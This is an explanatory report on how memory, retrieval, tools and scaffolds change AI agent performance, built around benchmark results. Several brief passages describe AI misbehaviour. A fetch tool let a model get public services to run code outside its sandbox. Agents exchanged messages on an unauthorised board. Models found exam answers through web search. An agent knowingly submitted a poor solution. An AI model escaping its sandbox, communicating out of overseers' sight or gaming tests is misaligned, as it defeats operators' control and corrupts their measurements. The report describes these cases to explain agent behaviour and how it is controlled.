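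Outdated knowledge caused surprisingly few of the remaining failures. Of 2,970 programs written with all this help, 195 ignored the update, and GPT-5 mini classified only 16.4 per cent of those (about 32 programs, or 1 per cent of the total) as using the old function alone. Another 42.1 per cent of the 195 left out a requirement of the update, which may also reflect outdated knowledge when the change was small. A further 781 programs adopted the update but failed to run, most often because they passed it the wrong inputs. Programs also often failed when they used entirely new functions, which had no old version to compete with. Even with full documentation, only about 64 per cent of these programs ran, against 58 per cent for modified functions. The models tested are well behind current ones, but the pattern matches CL-bench, where models mostly failed by ignoring or misapplying what the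 context contained.

Trained knowledge therefore seems to be a fairly weak barrier to new facts. The rounding rule contradicts no strong belief the billing agent has about that company, and an instruction to follow the documentation should settle most of any remaining conflict. It is harder to reverse a familiar meaning, or to correct an agent that has already committed to an answer. If the agent says early in a session that invoices are rounded at the total, it may follow the documentation less reliably than if it had read the rule first.

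Because models accept facts from context so easily, training gives limited protection against false ones. Developers can train a model to defer more or less to context, and the gap between the commercial and open models in the first table suggests that they have made different choices. That training shapes how the model treats documents in general, but it does not establish whether a particular document is true.

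## Can learning from one session carry over and build up?

Saving a note from one session is easier than making it improve later work. The note has to be right and reach the model when it matters, and the model has to act on it. Researchers test whether saved notes help by giving the same agent the same series of tasks twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start for every task.

### Five steps and how each one fails

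Suppose the billing agent has spent a day on the fault in the discount code. Persistent memory then works as a loop in which the agent writes down a lesson, the system stores it, and the model applies it when it is selected for a later session. The agent should revise the lesson if it proves wrong or out of date.

To write a lesson, an agent has to decide what an experience showed, often from a single case. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) describes an agent that forecast furniture sales year after year. It decided that its forecast for a bed frame in New York had been too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. Its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided that its forecast had been too low, and predicted growth of about 16 per cent a year, from 321 frames to 580. Both times, the agent let the latest result override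 what it had learned about the long run.

A store has limited room, so the system must also decide what to drop, but more room is not always better. *PEEK* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a short map of a large body of text and kept it in the prompt while they answered a series of questions about the text. Agents scored higher with a 1,024-token map than with a 512-token or 2,048-token map on all three sets of questions, though on one set they did almost as well with the 512-token map.

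Selection fails when the right record exists but the agent doesn't use it. In another of Asawa's tasks, an agent estimated survival from a fictional disease for 36 groups of patients, using one study at a time. Its fifteenth study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups. Earlier studies had measured those variables, and the agent had seen the results, but it decided these groups belonged to some other study. It submitted the same estimates for all 28 and earned almost no reward.

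A lesson that reaches the model can also do harm. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, found that very specific notes from earlier projects led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model. Agents also seem to struggle to revise what they have learned. When Asawa and colleagues changed a database halfway through a series of questions, agents often kept their early, mistaken beliefs about it even after being told their answers were wrong.

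### What the system keeps

The simplest method is to keep the whole history in the context. This avoids writing notes or selecting what to keep, because the model rereads everything and works out what is relevant. But the history grows with every task and takes more computation to reread, until it no longer fits in the context.

With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes and the software inserts them at the start of each step. A searchable store leaves less of this work to the model. Mem0, a widely used example, extracts separate memories from each step and later fetches those that best match the current step. Asawa and colleagues set it to fetch ten memories at a time.

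*Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE, maintains a playbook of strategies. After each task, the system reviews what happened and makes small edits to the playbook. Rewriting the whole playbook each time would be simpler but could lose older entries.

A *skill library* stores procedures for an agent to reuse. Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, wrote its skills as short programs. It saved a program only after checking that the program had achieved its goal, and new programs could call old ones. This arrangement is the most likely to produce compounding gains, since new skills can build on old ones. Later libraries often hold written instructions instead, which suit a wider range of work but are harder to check because they can't be run like programs.

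### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues at Berkeley, Wisconsin and the data company Snorkel AI built a test of whether such systems improve with experience. Its short name is also CL-bench, but it is separate from the Tencent and Fudan test of learning from a supplied context. It has 301 instances in six sequences. The instances in each sequence share a hidden regularity that a model could not know from training, so a system that discovers it should do better on later instances. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each sequence.

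| Sequence | Instances | What a system can learn | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which radio channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap between reported and true channels |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 | The layout and test commands of two software projects | Fixing a bug in few steps |
| Cohort studies | 20 | Which traits predict survival, across five differently coded studies | Beating a simple average |
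| Database exploration | 40 | The names, units and quirks of an unfamiliar database | A correct answer after few queries |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | Profit per hand |
| Sales prediction | 12 | Growth rates of products in three stores | Accurate forecasts |

A strong model could earn a high reward on these tasks without learning anything from them. The main measure is therefore *gain*, the reward a system earns with its memory minus the reward it earns when it starts every instance afresh. For example, in database exploration the agent may use up to 15 queries per question, and a correct answer earns 1 − (queries used)/15. If memory lets it answer after one query instead of three, its reward rises from 0.80 to 0.93, a gain of 0.13.

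Gains in poker winnings and in forecast accuracy have different units, so they can't simply go into one average. Asawa and colleagues first convert each into a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 5.18 of a possible 12 points on sales prediction. With its whole history it earned 10.02, so it gained 4.84 of the 6.82 points it had been missing, a normalised gain of 71 per cent. The aggregate is the mean of the six such shares.

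### Where the gains came from

On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, Sonnet 4.6 with its plain history had an aggregate gain of 24.1 per cent. Mem0 reached 22.4 per cent and the ACE playbook 7.7 per cent, both with GPT-5.4. The paper gives 25.4, 20.2 and 8.6 per cent for the same systems. In both sets of figures, the best system captured about a quarter of the improvement open to it.

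Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms systems built to manage memory. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the top system also uses a different model from Mem0. With GPT-5.4, plain history gained 20.1 per cent and Mem0 20.2 per cent at almost the same cost, both with wide margins of error, though plain history earned more total reward. The playbook was clearly worse and cost more than three times as much to run.

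The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table applies the formula above to the published totals for each task, and its bottom row matches the paper's aggregates.

| Normalised gain, % | Plain history, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Plain history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 24 | 23 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Codebase adaptation | 23 | 8 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
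| Cohort studies | 7 | 16 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Database exploration | 25 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Sales prediction | 71 | 75 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Average | 25 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 9 |

Sales prediction accounts for almost half of Sonnet's total gain with plain history. In that task, the agent receives only one store's sales for the past year, but an agent with memory can keep the figures from earlier years. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more data, which is useful but doesn't require the agent to learn a clever lesson.

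All twelve systems gained at least a little on sales prediction, spectrum monitoring and database exploration. Memory often lowered performance on the other three tasks, which account for all 16 negative gains among the 72 combinations of system and task. The worst case was GPT-5.4 with a notepad on the cohort studies, where its reward fell from 1.38 to 0.48 of a possible 3.24, a normalised gain of −48 per cent. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stake) over 120 hands without memory and only 115 with a notepad. Smaller differences at poker mean little, though, because Asawa and colleagues ran each version without memory only once, and GPT-5.4's winnings in those runs ranged from 81 to 142 across four set-ups.

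The playbook gained nothing on spectrum monitoring, where GPT-5.4 with its plain history captured 38 per cent of the possible improvement. Gu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. ACE collects strategies for doing a task, whereas an agent here needs to remember facts, such as which channels it has already seen. Zhang, who led the work on ACE, also co-wrote *PEEK*, so the criticism does not come only from a rival group.

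Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first instance after conditions changed, such as a new opponent at poker, separately from the gain on later instances. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its plain history, gained almost nothing on those first instances. They mostly benefited from repeated exposure to the same conditions and did worse whenever the conditions changed. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most learning, though it adapted less well to new information.

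### Newer models

The most recent model on that leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.7. Qin and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on machine learning research tasks. For each task, an agent had 30 minutes to build the best predictor it could for a dataset, and it could submit several solutions before choosing a final one. Related tasks came in series of three to five. A persistent agent kept its conversation, files and code from one task to the next, while a reset agent started from scratch on each task.

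They measured final quality on a scale that reaches 100, and speed as the average, over the 30 minutes, of the best score so far. If an agent finds its first solution, worth 80 points, after 6 minutes and never improves on it, its speed score is 80 × 24/30 = 64. If it finds the same solution after 15 minutes, its speed score is 40, although its final quality is the same.

| Agent | Final score, reset | Change in speed score with memory | Change in final score with memory |
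|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Memory made all five agents faster on average, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. Agents with memory led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner and, for some agents, from that solution being better. When Qin and colleagues measured each agent's improvement from the time of its first valid solution, every agent improved less with memory than without.

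The strongest models gained least in final quality, perhaps because they already found good solutions without help. The smaller speed gains are uncertain because most comparisons ran only once, and repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Sol differed by as much as 7 points on that measure.

Some of the results suggest that gains accumulate. On artificial data sets that share a known structure, four of the five agents had a larger speed advantage on every later task than on the first. But no memory carries into the first task, so the same pattern would appear if the benefit rose once after that task and then stopped growing. *Learning on the Job*, discussed earlier, had a related limit, because its agent repeated the same banking tasks in every round. Series of three to five tasks are also short. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses series of 100 subtasks, in which agents write and edit their own skills. It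 likewise compares agents that work through a series with agents that do each subtask independently.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a broader range of work, with 120 professional assignments of five levels each. An agent must pass each level to unlock the next. In one assignment, about a chip company that uses an outdated processor design, the agent lists relevant fixes in the first level, and the later levels build on that list. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of the assignments.

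These scores don't isolate the effect of memory, because the main experiments had no version that reset between levels. The reported comparison is between agents that had one attempt per level and agents that received feedback after a failure and could try again. Feedback and retries raised scores by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. Passing is also strict, as on the Tencent and Fudan test, because an agent must meet every criterion for a level, about 27 on average.

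### Remembering one source well

An agent may also return many times to the same material, such as a company's manuals. CL-bench, from Tencent and Fudan, can test this because each of its contexts comes with several tasks. Gu and colleagues used it to test PEEK, which keeps a map of what the material contains, how it is organised and which facts have proved useful.

After a task, PEEK updates the map. A model first examines the record of the agent's work, proposes new entries and labels the existing ones as helpful, harmful, neutral or stale. Another call to the model turns this into specific additions, deletions and replacements. If the map is then longer than 1,024 tokens, the software deletes the entries with the lowest scores, starting with the less important sections. Freezing the map once it was full, instead of deleting entries, reduced scores by about 10 points on average on questions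 that required combining evidence from long texts.

The next table gives the percentage of CL-bench tasks each system solved. RLM is an agent that searches a long text by writing code.

| Agent and model | No carried-over memory | ACE playbook | PEEK map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLM, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| RLM, GPT-5.5 | 32 | 26 | 38 |
| RLM, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5-mini | 30 | 24 | 34 |

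PEEK helped in all four cases, whereas the playbook helped in one and hurt in three. Keeping the whole conversation also reduced the RLM agent's score with GPT-5-mini, from 14 to 12 per cent. Plain history did well on Continual Learning Bench, however, so the best kind of memory probably depends on the task. The samples were small, as every percentage is a multiple of two, which would fit 50 tasks. If there were 50, PEEK's gain with Codex amounts to two tasks.

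### Telling good lessons from bad

A memory that collects lessons without checking them can get worse as it grows. Suppose a share *p* of the lessons an agent writes are good, that each good one adds *b* to later performance, and that each bad one subtracts *h*. A filter keeps good lessons with probability *k* and bad ones with probability *m*. The expected change from each new lesson is then

*pkb* − (1 − *p*)*mh*

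Suppose 60 per cent of lessons are good, a good lesson adds *b* = 1 point, and a bad one takes away *h* = 2. The harm from a bad lesson could easily be larger than the gain from a good one, because a bad lesson may stop the agent from looking for the right answer. An agent that keeps everything changes by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points per lesson, so 50 lessons leave it 10 points worse off. Throwing away half at random only halves the loss. With a filter that keeps 90 per cent of good lessons and 30 per cent of bad ones, the average change is 0.54 − 0.24 = +0.3 points per lesson before filtering, so 50 lessons add 15 points. This calculation ignores interactions between lessons, but it shows why the agent needs some information about which lessons are good. Choosing which lessons to keep is the selection part of Byrnes's list of generating, selecting and building on ideas.

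The tasks in Continual Learning Bench differ in how much of this information they supply. In spectrum monitoring, a later scan can confirm that a channel exists. In database exploration, the agent learns that an answer was wrong. The cohort task gives no score between studies, so the agent has to judge its beliefs by whether the studies agree. At poker, the agent sees whether it won, but a bad strategy can win with good cards. Sales prediction gives one score for 75 forecasts without showing which ones were wrong. This may help explain the agent's changes of mind about the bed frame. The pattern isn't perfect, since agents on the codebase task could run tests and their gains were still uneven.

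*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Ctx2Skill, a method in which a system uses its own feedback to build written skills from a document, without human help or any outside check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, invents tasks about the document and criteria for grading them. Another, the Reasoner, attempts the tasks, and a Judge marks each answer. The system uses the Reasoner's failures to improve the Reasoner's skills, and its successes to make the Challenger's next tasks harder. The model's weights do not change. The finished skills raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench, a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan, from 21.1 to 25.8 per cent, and GPT-4.1's from 11.1 to 16.5 per cent.

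Left to run, this loop can degrade in a way that Si and colleagues call adversarial collapse. The Challenger invents ever more extreme tasks, and the Reasoner's skills become specialised for them and less useful for ordinary questions. The Judge can't detect this, because it sees only the newest tasks. Si and colleagues therefore save one very hard and one easy task from each round. At the end they test every earlier version of the skills on both groups and choose the one with the highest value of

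(hard tasks solved + 1)/(hard tasks + 1) × (easy tasks solved + 1)/(easy tasks + 1)

With five tasks of each kind, a version that solves none of the hard tasks and all of the easy ones scores 1/6 × 1, or 0.17. One that solves two hard and four easy tasks scores 3/6 × 5/6, or 0.42, so the system ranks it higher. Multiplying the two rates favours versions that do reasonably well on both. The check is still internal, so if the model misreads a rule in the document, the invented task, the grading criteria and the resulting skill may all contain the same mistake.

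Even careful notes may not help much. In one experiment, Qin and colleagues had agents summarise their work on cards that listed each claim with its evidence, the agent's confidence, and the conditions under which it might fail. Every later task began in a fresh session with only the cards, which came from either related tasks or an unrelated series. Relevant cards improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points over unrelated cards for three of the four agents, but slowed the search that followed. Their effect on the final result was small for three agents and negative for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved final results over no cards about as much as relevant ones did, so part of the benefit may come from general advice about how to work.

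A wrong entry can affect every later session that loads it. If the billing agent notes that a failing test is unreliable when it failed because of a real fault, the agent may ignore the same warning for months. Records can also spread between agents. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised. Qin and colleagues suggest recording where each lesson came from and when it applies, and revising it only when evidence supports the change. For the billing agent, that could mean saving the test's output with the note and running the test again before relying on the note.

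## How much do retrieval and tools add?

When the billing agent reruns a failing test, it gets new evidence, whereas its note only records what it concluded earlier. Tools such as the test command can supply information that is in neither the weights nor the notes, but the model has to call them correctly and use the results well.

### One call, step by step

Suppose an invoice has three lines of $1.114 each and the agent wants to know the correct total. Before work begins, the scaffold puts a description of every tool into the context, with its name, its purpose and a *schema*, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and their format. If one of the tools runs short programs, the exchange of request and result described earlier goes like this:

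1. The model outputs a request that names the tool and fills in the schema, in this case with a program that rounds each line and adds the results.
2. The scaffold recognises the request, pauses the model and passes the program on.
3. The computer runs the program. The model takes no part in this.
4. The scaffold adds the output, 3.33, to the context as text. If the program had crashed, it would add the error message.
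5. The model reads the longer context and either makes another request or answers.

A program that rounded only the total would have returned 3.34, so the wrong program gives a wrong answer just as promptly.

Retrieval follows the same steps, with a search query as the input. Many search programs turn the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and return the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. The model receives only those passages. If the search misses the rounding rule, the agent may have no indication that the rule exists.

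### The same model with and without tools

The clearest way to measure what tools add is to give one model the same questions with and without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, includes several such comparisons. The last column below divides each gain by the largest possible gain, as in the previous section.

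| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 | 76% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 | 75% |
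| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 | 76% |
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 | 29% |

The gain from retrieval and tools depends mostly on what the task requires and what the tools supply, such as facts, exact computation, a check on the model's work or a way to act.

### Facts

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists. The tools were web search, web page fetching and code execution, so the gain does not come only from looking up facts. The gain is small partly because the questions are meant to resist a quick internet search. Models that know less may gain more. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes DeepSeek's own figures for V4-Pro, which scored 42.7 per cent without tools and 60.0 per cent with them, though DeepSeek does not specify the tools.

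A model that can search the web during a public test may also find the answers. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam, uses another model to review the transcripts, and marks any answer taken from such a source as wrong. The effect seems small, at least in the cases it detects. When Anthropic (2026) improved its detection for the older Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more cases, and the score with tools fell from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent.

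Retrieval should help more when the answer is in records that training could not have included. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gave two models 25 tasks under three conditions. In one, the agents had Grafana/Loki, a monitoring service that holds system logs. In another, they also had a chat program and a project tracker. In the third, they had none of these tools.

| Tasks solved out of 25 | None of the three | Monitoring only | All three |
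|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The monitoring service helped both models, but the other two tools added nothing. With so few tasks, a difference of three or four could still be partly luck.

A search tool's benefit also depends on the system around it. *MAESTRO* (2026) compared several multi-agent systems with web search on and off. CRAG, a retrieval design, improved with search in 83.3 per cent of runs, with a median accuracy gain of 35.7 per cent, but gains were uneven across the other designs. Without search, the model tended to write longer, more speculative answers, so removing a tool does not always reduce computation.

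### Computation and checking

Chartography tests whether a model can read values from 100 specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. The tools provided are a program for cropping the image and a small computer environment containing the image file and standard software. With these, a model can enlarge part of a chart or calculate with exact positions instead of estimating by eye. The tools removed about three quarters of the failures for each of the three models tested, although the models' scores without tools differed by 13 points. The gain is large because the models seem to fail mainly from a lack of precision, which the tools supply.

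A tool can also check an answer without helping to find it. Suppose a model writes a correct proof in one attempt out of five. If it makes ten independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct one, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Without the checker, the model would have to pick an attempt at random and still be right only 20 per cent of the time. Real attempts often share the same mistake, so the true benefit is smaller. Checkers are especially useful for long formal proofs, where one invalid step spoils the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a language that a program can verify line by line.

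The benefit of checking is hard to measure separately because a model can use the same code tool to calculate an answer and to test it. ArXivMath, which takes its questions from recent research papers, has this problem. Mythos 5.1 attempted each of 49 problems four times, and got 179 of 196 attempts right without tools and 184 with them. The difference is small, and the model had little room to improve. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the papers were in the model's training data.

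Clearer evidence comes from *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026), in which a model writes tools and then revises them over several rounds. The process stopped improving when the model could reread its own code but got no feedback from the environment where the tools would run.

### Action

Some benchmarks grade the files an agent produces, so a model without tools scores zero by construction, even if it can describe the right solution. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, is one example. Keeping the tools and changing the model is more informative here. With Claude Code as the scaffold, Fable 5 solved 24.7 per cent of the tasks and Fable 5.1 solved 52.6 per cent. Given the same terminal access, how much of the work a model finished depended largely on its weights.

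A tool for looking things up can also let a model act. Anthropic found in internal testing that if a tool for fetching web pages accepted any address the model wrote, the model could construct addresses that got public web services to run its code. This code would run outside the model's *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and could make arbitrary web requests. Anthropic therefore limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results.

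### When a tool makes the answer worse

Adding a tool changes the context even if the model never needs the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave models a related but unnecessary tool for questions they could answer unaided, and the models then failed on some of those questions. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised the share of questions they answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also made models use the tool less in some cases where they needed it.

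Using the tool can itself cause errors. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) studied questions padded with distracting text and separated the benefit of a tool's result from the cost of requesting it:

net gain = benefit of the result − cost of the calling procedure

To call a tool, the model has to interrupt its reasoning, write a request in the required format and then resume. The study calls this overhead the "tool-use tax". Step-by-step reasoning without tools beat real tool use for every combination of task and model. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the loss from the overhead was more than twice the gain from the tools. The loss was larger on arithmetic word problems, where an early mistake affects every later step, than on questions that required finding facts in documents. The models tested were fairly small, and Anthropic's figures show clear net gains for larger ones.

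Even stronger models can do worse with tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that a Gemini 3 model's average score fell by 11.49 per cent when it could use tools, and attributed the drop to unnecessary material in the context. The Llama models had a much larger penalty, 49.15 per cent on simple questions. Across all the models, the number of tool calls hardly depended on difficulty, averaging 0.93 for a simple question and only 0.05 to 0.15 more for a complex one.

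A model may also fail to call a tool when it should. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) first determined which questions each model could answer alone, then offered a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. Models wrongly decided whether to call the tool on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic questions and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual ones, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B used the calculator too often and the search tool too rarely, so a general instruction to use tools more, or less, would have fixed one problem and worsened the other.

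### Why the gain from a tool runs out

The effect of a given tool on a fixed set of tasks can be written as

score = *a* + *su* − *h*

With a tool, the model's score is *a* + *us* − *h*. Here *a* is the share of tasks it solves alone, and *s* is the share it fails only because it lacks what the tool supplies. It uses the tool successfully on a fraction *u* of the tasks in *s*, and *h* is the share of tasks it would have solved alone but spoils by using the tool. If *a* is 40 per cent, *s* is 30 per cent, *u* is 0.6 and *h* is 5 per cent, the score is 40 + 18 − 5 = 53 per cent. Better instructions or notes about the tool could raise the score to at most 70 per cent, when *u* is 1 and *h* is 0. This is a level gain, although it may arrive gradually as the system learns to use the tool.

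The banking test described earlier shows such a limit. Even with the critical documents already in the prompt, the best models solved only about 40 per cent of the tasks. A perfect search tool would probably still leave those models with more than half the tasks unsolved, because *s* is small and the remaining failures have other causes.

Better weights can also reduce the gain from tools by making them less necessary. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scores 73.4 per cent on Chartography without tools, against 44.8 per cent for Fable 5.1. That 28.6-point rise is about two thirds of what tools had added to Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the same page reports 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 65.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. That 8.6-point rise is about twice the 4.1 points that tools had added to Fable 5.1.

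### Tools that models write for themselves

The limit on *s* assumes a fixed set of tools, but a model that can write programs may be able to add to that set. The billing agent could write a program that recomputes every invoice from its lines and lists those that are off by a cent. If the program takes 40 minutes to write and saves two minutes per invoice, it makes up the time spent writing it after 20 invoices. The saving per invoice is still a level gain, and it would compound only if such tools helped the agent write better tools, as Voyager's saved skills could.

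Some methods make a new tool for each problem and do not keep it. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a model to write a Python function and its schema, call the function, and compose an answer from the result, which takes about three model calls per problem. Training rewarded the model for writing tools that it could also call reliably. The study also describes systems that keep a library of tools. These have to find the right tool each time, and one of them puts the whole library in the prompt, so it has to trim the library to keep it small.

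*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* describes a system that turns standard operating procedures, the written instructions for routine work, into programs. Models often make mistakes, including errors of calculation, when they follow such procedures from a prompt. The system checks its programs against cases from real operations with known answers, while the closest earlier work on turning procedures into code used only a benchmark. The known answers show when a program is wrong. Without them, a billing agent could misread the rounding rule, write the mistake into its program, and apply it to every invoice.

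## How much does the scaffold around a model add?

The scaffold that carries out a model's tool calls also determines what else the model reads, how many attempts it gets and when the work ends.

### What a scaffold consists of

The core of a scaffold is the loop of requests and results described in the previous section, which runs until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Some scaffolds contain little else. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes ReAct, one of METR's two default scaffolds, as such a loop. Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool.

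The commercial coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have much longer system prompts than METR's scaffolds, and these prompts include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each extra line adds tokens at every step.

Before each action, METR's other default scaffold, Triframe, calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated action. As with the ten proof attempts in the previous section, extra proposals help only if something can pick out a good one, and here the model itself has to do that.

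Claude Code can also start *subagents*, which are separate runs of the model with their own contexts. A subagent can search a large codebase and return a short report, which keeps the rest of the search out of the main context. Retries are simpler than subagents. For example, the billing company's engineers prevented their agent from finishing until every test passed.

When a long task fills the context, mini-SWE-agent stops. Other scaffolds use *truncation*, which deletes the oldest messages, or *compaction*, which replaces them with a summary.

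### One model, two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

How a scaffold handles old context made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a human baseline.

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management. The table shows the results by reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

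| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
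| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had suggested in July why this might matter. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per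 cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Where Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, its Provider Adapter runs also used 49 per cent fewer tokens in total.

It is less clear which of the two changes helped Astra more. The adapter raised its score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain therefore probably came from compaction or some other difference between the set-ups.

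The adapter let Astra keep what it had worked out for itself and gave it no information about the games, so the 37-point difference partly measures how much the Standard harness took away. OpenAI argues that tests should retain its models' reasoning because its training and products do. ARC Prize replied in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a common set-up without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair. It now reports both kinds of score. The adapter's score is more relevant to what a deployed system can do, while the Standard score is better for comparing models.

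Comparing models tested in different harnesses is misleading because it mixes the effect of the model with that of the scaffold. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in a different harness with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by about 55 points, more than the change of scaffold added to Astra.

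Some scaffolds contain knowledge about the task, and their gains may not carry over to a new task. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3 per cent on the public games for a scaffold whose designers put as much human intelligence into it as they could.

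### Coding agents in different scaffolds

Differences between scaffolds for coding have mostly been much smaller. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It compared Claude Code and Codex with its own default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating the comparison on many random samples of the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, so Codex may have been slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

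The run records suggest one reason why the commercial products did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Both products are mostly used by people who check in on the work, but nobody does so in METR's tasks. The comparison may therefore understate what these scaffolds add in ordinary use.

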